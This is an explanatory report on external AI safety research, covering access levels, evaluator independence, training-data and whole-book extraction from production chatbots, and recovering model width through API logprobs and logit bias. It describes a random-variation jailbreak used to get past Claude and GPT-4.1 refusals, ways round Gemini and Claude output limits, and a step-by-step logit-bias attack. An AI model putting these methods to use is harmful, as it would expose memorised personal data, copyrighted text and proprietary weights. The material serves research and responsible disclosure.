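# What external researchers have found about AI safety, and with what access

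## Who counts as an external researcher, and what access they can have

External AI safety researchers study AI models but do not work for the companies that built them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and publish part of the results, usually in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. External researchers check those claims and search for problems the company missed or had no reason to look for. Some attack public chatbots, some measure bias, some study the internal workings of models that anyone can download, and some test new models before launch at the company's invitation.

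An external researcher is anyone who studies a model but is not employed by its developer, the company that trained the model and usually sells access to it. This includes a professor on a government grant, and also a security firm that the developer pays and that must show the developer its report before publication. Such researchers differ in how freely they can report their findings and how much of the model they can see, so readers need to know both.

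### Who the researchers are, and how independent

Six kinds of people and organisations do most of this work:

- Academics, who study models at universities and mostly aim at publication.
- Evaluation organisations, many of them non-profit, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, name Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own.
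- Government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links such bodies from nine countries and the European Union, Kenya and Singapore among them.
- Security firms, such as Irregular, which look for flaws in models much as they would in other software.
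- Rival AI companies, which have the staff and equipment to test a competitor's model well and a commercial interest in the result.
- Individuals, often with nothing more than a paid subscription.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice probably has the strictest definition of independence in use. Developers can sign the code's commitments to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions (European Commission, 2025). A firm that depends on developers' fees would struggle to meet this definition. A government institute easily meets the financial part, but it often needs the developer to agree before it can see a model ahead of release.

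Independence is better treated as a matter of degree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into conditions that an evaluator can meet separately: the freedom to choose methods and publish conclusions without undue influence, the technical means to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep going. The paper opens with a joint exercise in 2025 in which government institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan staff built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. No document records Kenya running the models itself. The paper also codes twelve African evaluation projects from public documents. Teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing, money or model access never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small and the coding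 involves judgement, but the pattern is plausible, because a researcher who relies on a company's credits has a reason to avoid findings that could end that support, even if the company applies no pressure.

Financial pressure is also the easiest to spot. The RUSI paper, for example, states that Google's support made it possible. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes financial conflicts of interest, which disclosure and recusal can manage, from political and ideological ones, which are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who has spent years warning that AI is dangerous also has something at stake, as does an institute whose government wants to attract AI investment.

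### What there is to see inside a model

A large language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Chat products do not normally show these token probabilities, but they help researchers study behaviour that is too rare to catch easily by asking. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, a researcher who asks 1,000 times still has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A researcher with token probabilities can estimate the answer's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model never gives that answer during testing.

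Training sets the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it turns an input into those probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and change the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. They differ with every input, while the weights stay the same, so researchers can use activations to study what the model is doing with a particular question. Gradients measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would raise or lower a chosen score. An attacker can use them to adjust an input step by step towards one that makes the model fail.

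Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on a new, usually small, set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and external researchers use it to test how easily those refusals can be removed. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Products often hide this text or show only a summary, so "raw" chain of thought refers to the full text.

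A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Another example is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens what users send or what the main model produces and blocks what it flags. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all requests in a forbidden area, such as help with biological weapons.

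An outsider's access to this machinery depends first on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a chat product or an API, which lets other software send it requests. A production model is the version the public uses this way, with its safeguards in place.

### Levels of access

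The standard vocabulary for access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI and added the term "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built, tested and deployed the model.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more | Standard test sets, hand-written jailbreaks, automated trial and error, attacks first built on an open-weight model |
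| Grey-box | Black-box access plus extras: token probabilities, fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought or a version with safeguards off | Attacks guided by probabilities, better estimates of rare behaviour, searches for abilities that refusal training hides |
| White-box | The weights, and so the activations and gradients | Attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the model's internal representations, study of how it arrives at an answer |
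| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the training data, checking the developer's methods, aiming new tests at gaps in the old ones |

Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot rule failures out with a finite number of queries. It also doesn't show which part of a product produced a result. When a chatbot declines a request, the user cannot tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the request, or the model lacked the knowledge. To show what deeper access adds, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With the activations, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If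 it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than many transcripts that show no sign of it. The same researchers acknowledge that the tools for reading internal states are still imperfect.

They place "de facto white-box" access between grey and white. It lets a researcher run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface, but not copy the weights. This is meant to address security, developers' main objection to giving outsiders more access. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including model theft and compromised login details. Evaluators also take up staff time, and some of the information they want, such as the exact settings of a filter, would help an attacker if it leaked.

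Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. They count access to the raw chain of thought and to model versions without safeguards as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only the model's outputs. A stricter definition is clearer for comparing findings. Under it, black-box access means inputs and outputs alone, and any further access short of the weights is grey-box.

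Charnock and colleagues also ask what the EU Code requires in practice. As the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises it, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. They are exempt if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code asks for "appropriate" measures, and its glossary allows for best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues turn those three standards into three access levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it and time to work:

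- AL1, which they match to best practice, means queries to the model before release, including versions without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. Evaluators also get basic facts such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of its safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
- AL2, matched to the state of the art, adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the classifiers' responses and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests.
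- AL3, the "more innovative" level, adds activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers, a breakdown of the training data and the developer's complete internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use it all.

The match to the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they say the text leaves room for disagreement. They worked only from public information about current practice. They think developers could offer AL2 today. Access has sometimes fallen short even of AL1. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

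Outside-the-box access has expanded a little since then. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), in March 2026 METR piloted the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access to a developer's live internal systems. Most earlier outside evaluations did not include this access.

### What deeper access adds, and why independence is a separate question

The marginal value of deeper access is what it lets researchers find that shallower access would have missed. Suppose a university team sends a chatbot 5,000 requests for help with dangerous chemistry, and the chatbot refuses every one. The developer then lets the same team fine-tune the model on a hundred examples, and it gives correct instructions. The team is as independent as before, but fine-tuning access let it find an ability that the model had all along and that the refusals had hidden.

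Suppose two firms get the same access to a developer's safeguard classifier, and both find that it misses one harmful request in five. One firm has a grant from a charity and publishes the figure. The other has a contract that gives the developer the final say over wording, and its report says that the classifier "blocks the large majority of harmful requests". That is true, but it leaves out the miss rate, which readers most need to know. More access would not have helped them, because the second firm had already found the rate.

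According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders have the credibility that insiders lack but often don't have insiders' access. When a developer does give outsiders access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The benefit of additional access is also hard to measure. When a researcher finds a flaw with white-box access, a patient outsider with only a chat window might have found it too. The only way to tell is to have similar teams look for the same flaw with different access, and few such experiments exist.

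### Why the published record can mislead

Most of the evidence on external research comes from what researchers chose to publish, and they rarely publish failed attempts. If forty people each spend a month trying to jailbreak a model and two succeed, readers see two papers on successful jailbreaks and nothing from the other thirty-eight. They learn that the model can be jailbroken but not how hard that was, so models look easier to break than they are.

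Researchers also study what they can access, which can have the opposite effect. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI systems has historically used models whose weights, data and methods were open. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. The lack of white-box findings about closed models is therefore weak evidence about those models, because very few outsiders have had the chance to look. Counts of published studies by access level can show where researchers have been able to work, but not where the worst problems are.

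Researchers may also hold back what they find. Adan and colleagues cite work showing that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw, usually before publishing it, also delays some results so that the developer can fix the flaw before others copy the attack. By the time a finding is public, the model may no longer behave as described.

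An invited evaluator who is given too little information may find no problems, and the developer can present that as a pass. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot get a passing result by withholding information.

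## Training data extracted from deployed chatbots

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training data. External researchers have recovered some of it, mostly by prompting the models. The findings matter for privacy, because the data can include people's contact details, and for copyright, because it includes books that are still on sale.

### How researchers tell a copy from a lucky guess

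A model has memorised a passage when its weights store that passage in some form. Training data extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses the difference because a model can store text that nobody manages to extract. A successful extraction proves that the model memorised the passage, but a failed attempt is little evidence that it didn't.

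The hard part is showing that the output was copied from training data. A capable model will sometimes write "two cups on the table" without having memorised any of the novels that contain the phrase. A chatbot given a novel's opening line and told to repeat it can also do so even if the novel was never in its training data. To rule out both possibilities, researchers keep the matching text out of the request and look for a long word-for-word match with text the model probably trained on. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

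Long matches with training data are convincing evidence of memorisation because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gives each token of a passage a 90 percent probability, which is very high for text it has not memorised, it will write out all 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the power of 50). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set their threshold at 50 tokens after checking how much text news articles shared by chance with a large training set that predated them. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

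Careful studies also run a negative control by applying the same test to text the model cannot have seen, such as a novel published after training ended. If that text also tests positive, the test is counting coincidental matches as extraction.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported the first well-known extraction from a large language model. They studied GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released without the training data. They prompted it with short snippets of web text and searched Google by hand for any output that looked copied. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, each of which appeared in only one training document. Two members of the team worked at OpenAI, so the study was not fully external. Nasr and colleagues later estimated that the extracted text made up roughly 0.00001 percent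 of GPT-2's training data, and noted that this was a very loose lower bound because the manual checking was slow.

They replaced the manual search with an automatic one. They merged four public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection of text and built an index that could check billions of tokens of model output against it. The whole job took three weeks on one large rented machine. In a billion tokens of output from GPT-2, they found 165,628 different 50-token sequences that matched the collection. One long passage can contain many such sequences, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 600, but the gap is large enough to show that the original attack had worked far better than anyone had been able to confirm.

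Nasr and colleagues, many of them at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, then gave ChatGPT random snippets to continue. Only 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to a 50-token copy of training data, compared with 0.85 percent for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. But the researchers could also make ChatGPT repeat itself until it stopped behaving like a chatbot and began producing raw web text, and it then emitted training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in API fees they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included paragraphs from novels, complete poems and the personal details of dozens of people. The amount of training data they extracted was probably higher, because they could only confirm text that was in their own collection.

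The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. In early August other people had independently posted about the same trick, without realising that the strange output was training data. The researchers needed the nine-terabyte collection to show that this was a privacy problem.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed. Nasr and colleagues judged it safe to publish after the 90 days, but their disclosure statement describes no fix. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as one that worked on earlier versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI blocked it. But blocking one kind of request does not remove the text from the weights. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API and got it to reproduce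 parts of *New York Times* articles. He had grey-box access, which any paying customer could have bought.

### What open models showed

Outsiders can calculate how likely an open-weight model is to produce a given passage, and in some cases they also know exactly what it was trained on. Both kinds of access have made the evidence on memorisation much more precise.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The team took a window of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.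 They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, meaning the model would produce it word for word at least once in every 1,000 tries on average.

Most models had not memorised most of the books. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model, had memorised an average of only about 0.6 percent. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. For *Harry Potter*, 90.9 percent of the text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries, and 43.3 percent in passages that it would reproduce at least half the time. The once-in-100 figure was 25.5 percent for Llama 1 65B, an older Meta model, and 0.4 percent for the smaller Pythia 12B. Given the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly the whole novel.

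Two negative controls support these numbers. The team ran the test on novels from 2025, which appeared after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1 percent threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, and found matches only in widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

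Cooper and colleagues studied models that continue a text, not chatbots. They chose 200 books from Books3, half at random and half by hand, and the hand-picked half included titles they expected to be well memorised. The study therefore shows that a model can memorise a whole book, but it does not measure the share of all books that models have memorised.

Besides books and web pages, models can memorise the examples that developers use late in training to teach them to follow instructions, reason and behave safely. Companies regard this data as a competitive asset. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them then at Google DeepMind, looked for such examples in the output of open models. They worked mainly with OLMo 2, from the research institute AllenAI, which also published the complete training data. Developers mark up conversations with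 special symbols that first appear in this late stage of training. The researchers gave OLMo 2 only the opening symbols, and it generated questions and answers in the style of the late training data. They then looked up the closest match for each among the 939,000 published examples from one late stage of training.

Ordinary text comparison found almost no copying. In one case the model produced an arithmetic problem with the same equation, working and answer as a training example, but different wrong multiple-choice options. A standard measure of character-by-character similarity scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The researchers therefore used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It scored the pair at 0.99. Using this measure, they estimate that ordinary text comparison misses at least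 nine-tenths of the memorised material.

An embedding match is weaker evidence of copying than a 50-token verbatim match. Two teachers can write nearly the same arithmetic question without having seen each other's work, and the researchers set the embedding cut-off, 0.95, by reading samples and judging which looked copied. Whether or not every item was a copy, another model they trained on the extracted material recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A company that trains its model on a rival's outputs may therefore also be training on some of the rival's private data. The method does not carry over directly to closed models, because their users cannot normally control the special symbols.

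### Whole books from four production models

Until 2026, it was unknown whether anyone could extract a whole book from a commercial chatbot with its refusal training and filters in place. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, with only black-box access through the companies' APIs. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, according to the open-weight study.

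Researchers gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked for the rest of the passage. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused. For those two, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that randomly varies the wording and spelling of a request until one version gets through, and they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book. If a model continued the passage closely enough, they kept asking it to go on, sometimes hundreds of times, without giving it any more of the book's text.

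They scored the result with a measure they call near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall: the share of a book's words that the model reproduced, in order, in long and nearly exact passages. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every run of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any that are still shorter than 20 words.
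3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the length of the book.

For example, a model might copy the first 90 words of an invented 1,000-word story exactly, get one word wrong, and copy the next 60. It then drifts into its own version of the plot, which contains a 15-word run from the story, and much later copies another 80 words. The measure joins the 90-word and 60-word runs into one of 150 words. Step 2 removes the 15-word run, and step 3 removes the 80-word run. The score is 150 divided by 1,000, or 15 percent, although the model reproduced 245 of the story's words. The measure undercounts on purpose, so that stock phrases can't explain a high score.

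For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | nv-recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

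The word counts in the paper's appendix give slightly lower figures (92.3 percent for Claude and 74.0 percent for Gemini, for example) than these headline ones, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

Few other books could be extracted as completely. Claude reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and 70 percent of *The Hobbit*, but only 2 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and almost none of *Catch-22*. Apart from *Harry Potter*, no book passed 10 percent with Gemini, and only *The Great Gatsby* did with Grok, at 15 percent. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a lesser-known title, and for the negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four companies had finished collecting their training data.

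The researchers warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report a single run per book. GPT-4.1's low score is also partly due to the method, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, and it sometimes accepted a request it had just refused. They also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's website, which they could not reliably do through the API. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a model has memorised.

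Some safeguards worked for a while. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused to continue when its replies ran too long. The researchers got past both by adjusting their settings and requests.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. The researchers mention no reply from xAI. On 29 November they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. They do not claim that their report was the reason, and companies routinely retire old models. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December. The researchers published in January 2026.

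### What the rates say about ordinary use and copyright

None of these studies measured how often an ordinary user receives memorised text. The nearest figure is the 0.02 percent that Nasr and colleagues measured before their attack, but they got it by feeding ChatGPT random snippets. Ahmed and colleagues asked directly for the exact text of named works and, with two models, had to break a safeguard first. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a large sample of real conversations, which only the developers have. Extraction rates are better read as lower bounds on how much a model has memorised.

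In copyright cases, both sides have used such findings selectively. Cooper and colleagues describe plaintiffs who call language models giant copy machines and defendants who say the models hold only statistical patterns. Defendants also cite low average rates to present memorisation as a rare fault. But courts generally decide infringement one work at a time, so an average of 0.6 percent does not rebut the claim of an author whose whole book is in the weights. The variation between books also hurts plaintiffs who want to sue on behalf of all authors. The study included *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a novelist who sued Meta, and every model had memorised less than 0.4 percent of it.

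Memorisation raises a legal question even if no user ever sees the copied text, because some scholars argue that a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy of the book. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so in principle they could order a company to destroy a model. The argument is stronger against open-weight models, because their developers distribute the stored copy to anyone who downloads the model. By January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues, two American judges had held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A German court had ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics, finding that both the stored text and the output can infringe, and OpenAI was appealing.

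The harm to authors also depends on how expensive and difficult extraction is. Near-complete copies of books from Claude cost about $40 to $120 each, far more than the books themselves, which makes readers less likely to use chatbots as a free library. This argument is weaker for Gemini, which produced three-quarters of *Harry Potter* for $2.44 without a jailbreak.

The sharpest dispute is over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which used fine-tuning to extract books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one author's books and tested it on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. They reported recovering up to 85–90 percent of some books and suggested that such copies could replace the originals. Cooper, who has heard from current and prospective plaintiffs hoping to cite the study in court, argues that the method cannot support those figures.

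One objection is that the team counted any run of five matching words, far below the usual 37, and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, so coincidences could add up. They also prompted the models with detailed summaries of the passages they were looking for. A model that expands a summary containing the right names and events, in the right order, will produce some of the book's phrases without having memorised it. The team removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but that does not catch phrases the model put together from words scattered through the prompt.

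The team's own comparison test supports the same conclusion. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real books, it still scored 19.4 percent on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described this result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that the same score cannot count as almost nothing in a control if it counts as a fifth of a memorised book in the main results. Cooper also estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, which the team did not report.

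Cooper is not neutral, having co-written the ChatGPT attack and both studies that extracted whole books, and having worked until December 2025 at Microsoft, a defendant in a copyright case. But the main objections concern how the team defined and calculated their score, and anyone can check them against the paper and its published code. Cooper also accepts part of the result. Some of the fine-tuned models wrote out hundreds of consecutive words from books they had not seen in fine-tuning, which coincidence cannot explain. Fine-tuning probably brings out memorised text that ordinary requests miss, as it did with the *New York Times* articles. How much it brings out is unknown, because the team did not run their procedure on books published after the models' training ended.

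## Model parameters recovered through public APIs

Developers of closed models usually keep the size and architecture of those models secret. OpenAI left both out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. In March 2024 two teams showed that paying customers could work out some of this by sending ordinary requests to an API and doing linear algebra on the replies. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the internal width of five OpenAI models and copied the final layer of two of them. Carlini had also worked on the GPT-2 and ChatGPT extraction attacks, which recovered training text rather than model weights.

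### Why a model's outputs reveal its width

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's width. The model multiplies the hidden state by its final layer, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

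The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the models in Meta's first LLaMA family were between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers wide. The model computes all the token scores from a list of numbers only as long as its width, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

Take an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. To get a token's score, multiply the two numbers in its row by the two numbers in the hidden state and add the results:

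| Token | Row in the final layer | Prompt 1, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores in the last three columns. The third of these is the second minus the first, so it adds no information. Scores from any further prompt would add none either, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the prompt's scores are the same weighted sum of the first two score columns. Each list of scores has four numbers, but all the lists lie on one two-dimensional plane.

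The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others. It never exceeds the width, and it equals the width once the outsider has sent enough varied prompts, unless the final layer has redundant columns, which is very unlikely in practice. Researchers usually find the rank by computing the singular values, which measure how far the data spreads in each independent direction, and counting those that are not zero. For the three columns above, the singular values are about 8.9, 4.0 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the rank and the width are both two. More prompts would add zeros but never a third non-zero value.

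Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the surplus singular values are tiny instead of exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues sorted the values and looked for the largest proportional drop from one to the next. For five of six open-weight models of known width, their estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

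### How two API settings exposed the scores

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned only the logarithms of the probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias that let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of tokens they chose. According to OpenAI's documentation, this makes a token more or less likely, and a value of −100 usually bans the token while 100 usually forces it.

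With both features, a customer could work out the score of any token relative to a reference token:

1. Send a prompt and note the likeliest token, which serves as the reference.
2. Send the prompt again with the same large bias on four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the reference.
3. Compare each token's logprob with the reference token's, and subtract the bias.
4. Repeat with four more tokens.

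If a customer adds 20 to a token's score and its logprob comes back 13 higher than the reference token's, it would have been 7 lower without the bias. The customer can simply subtract the bias because softmax shifts all the scores by the same amount when it produces logprobs, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

To find the width, the customer needs slightly more prompts than the width and, for each prompt, scores for slightly more tokens than the width, but not for the whole vocabulary. A model 2,048 numbers wide would take about 2,100 prompts and 2,100 tokens, or about 1.1 million requests at four tokens per request, which software can send cheaply.

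### What the team recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues advance permission to attack five of its models. The researchers say they received advance permission for no other production models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
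| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team copied the full final layer only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other models. Those copies differed from the real layers by less than 0.0007 on average. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 on the open-weight models. The team then deleted the data.

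Even these copies are not exact in the ordinary sense. In the invented model, swapping the two columns of the final layer and the two numbers in every hidden state gives exactly the same scores. Countless other rearrangements do too, so an outsider cannot tell which version the developer uses. The researchers measured the error after finding the rearrangement that best lined up their copy with the real layer, which they could only do with OpenAI's help.

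The final layer is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, it holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4 percent of the total. The method works only on this layer because it depends on the layer being a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers include nonlinear steps, and the researchers see no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They also say the stolen layer has no immediate practical use.

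The width is more informative because wider models usually have more parameters, but it does not determine a model's size. Models of the same width can differ in depth, and some contain many alternative blocks of weights but use only a few for each token. The result mattered mainly because no one had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model. In a 2024 blog post on the attack, the team admitted that most researchers, including themselves, had dismissed such theft as impractical.

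The study was only partly external, since most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. They used grey-box access that any paying customer had. Beyond that, OpenAI gave them only permission and the correct answers to check their results against.

### A second team without the answers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. The three University of Southern California researchers collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, and put the cost at under $1,000. The API sometimes returned slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers used the gap between the two most likely tokens to tell which copy had produced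 each output.

The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, so the researchers concluded that the model was at most that wide. They guessed that its true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. About 500 of them would explain the gap. Most known models of that width use roughly 7 billion parameters per token, so the researchers inferred that this one did too.

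The inference to 4,096 is plausible but weak, because one of the widths OpenAI confirmed to the other team, 1,536 for babbage-002, is not a power of two. Finlayson and colleagues worked more independently and had no one at OpenAI to check their figure. OpenAI confirmed the other team's figure for the versions of GPT-3.5 that team studied, but the team had agreed not to publish it.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, but Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should consider leaving it open, because customers could use it to check what they were paying for. The plane in the toy example acts as an identifying mark, since two different models almost never share one. In tests on Pythia, an open family of models, an output from one stage of training fitted that stage's mark and not those of the stages just before and after. If a company quietly retrains its model,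 the mark changes. If the probabilities change but the mark doesn't, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

Customers could also catch a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own, although a little fine-tuning would defeat the test. The researchers thought these benefits outweighed the harm to developers, who lose little when a competitor learns a model's width. That judgement is reasonable for the width alone but less convincing for the full probabilities, which also help attackers imitate a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt, though Finlayson and colleagues point out that both threats already existed.

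### What OpenAI and Google changed

The first paper grew out of an idea from 2020, but the researchers realised only in October 2023 that it would work against commercial APIs. According to their blog post, they built a working attack in November, and in December they notified every company they knew was vulnerable and several that were not. After the customary 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined logprobs with logit bias.

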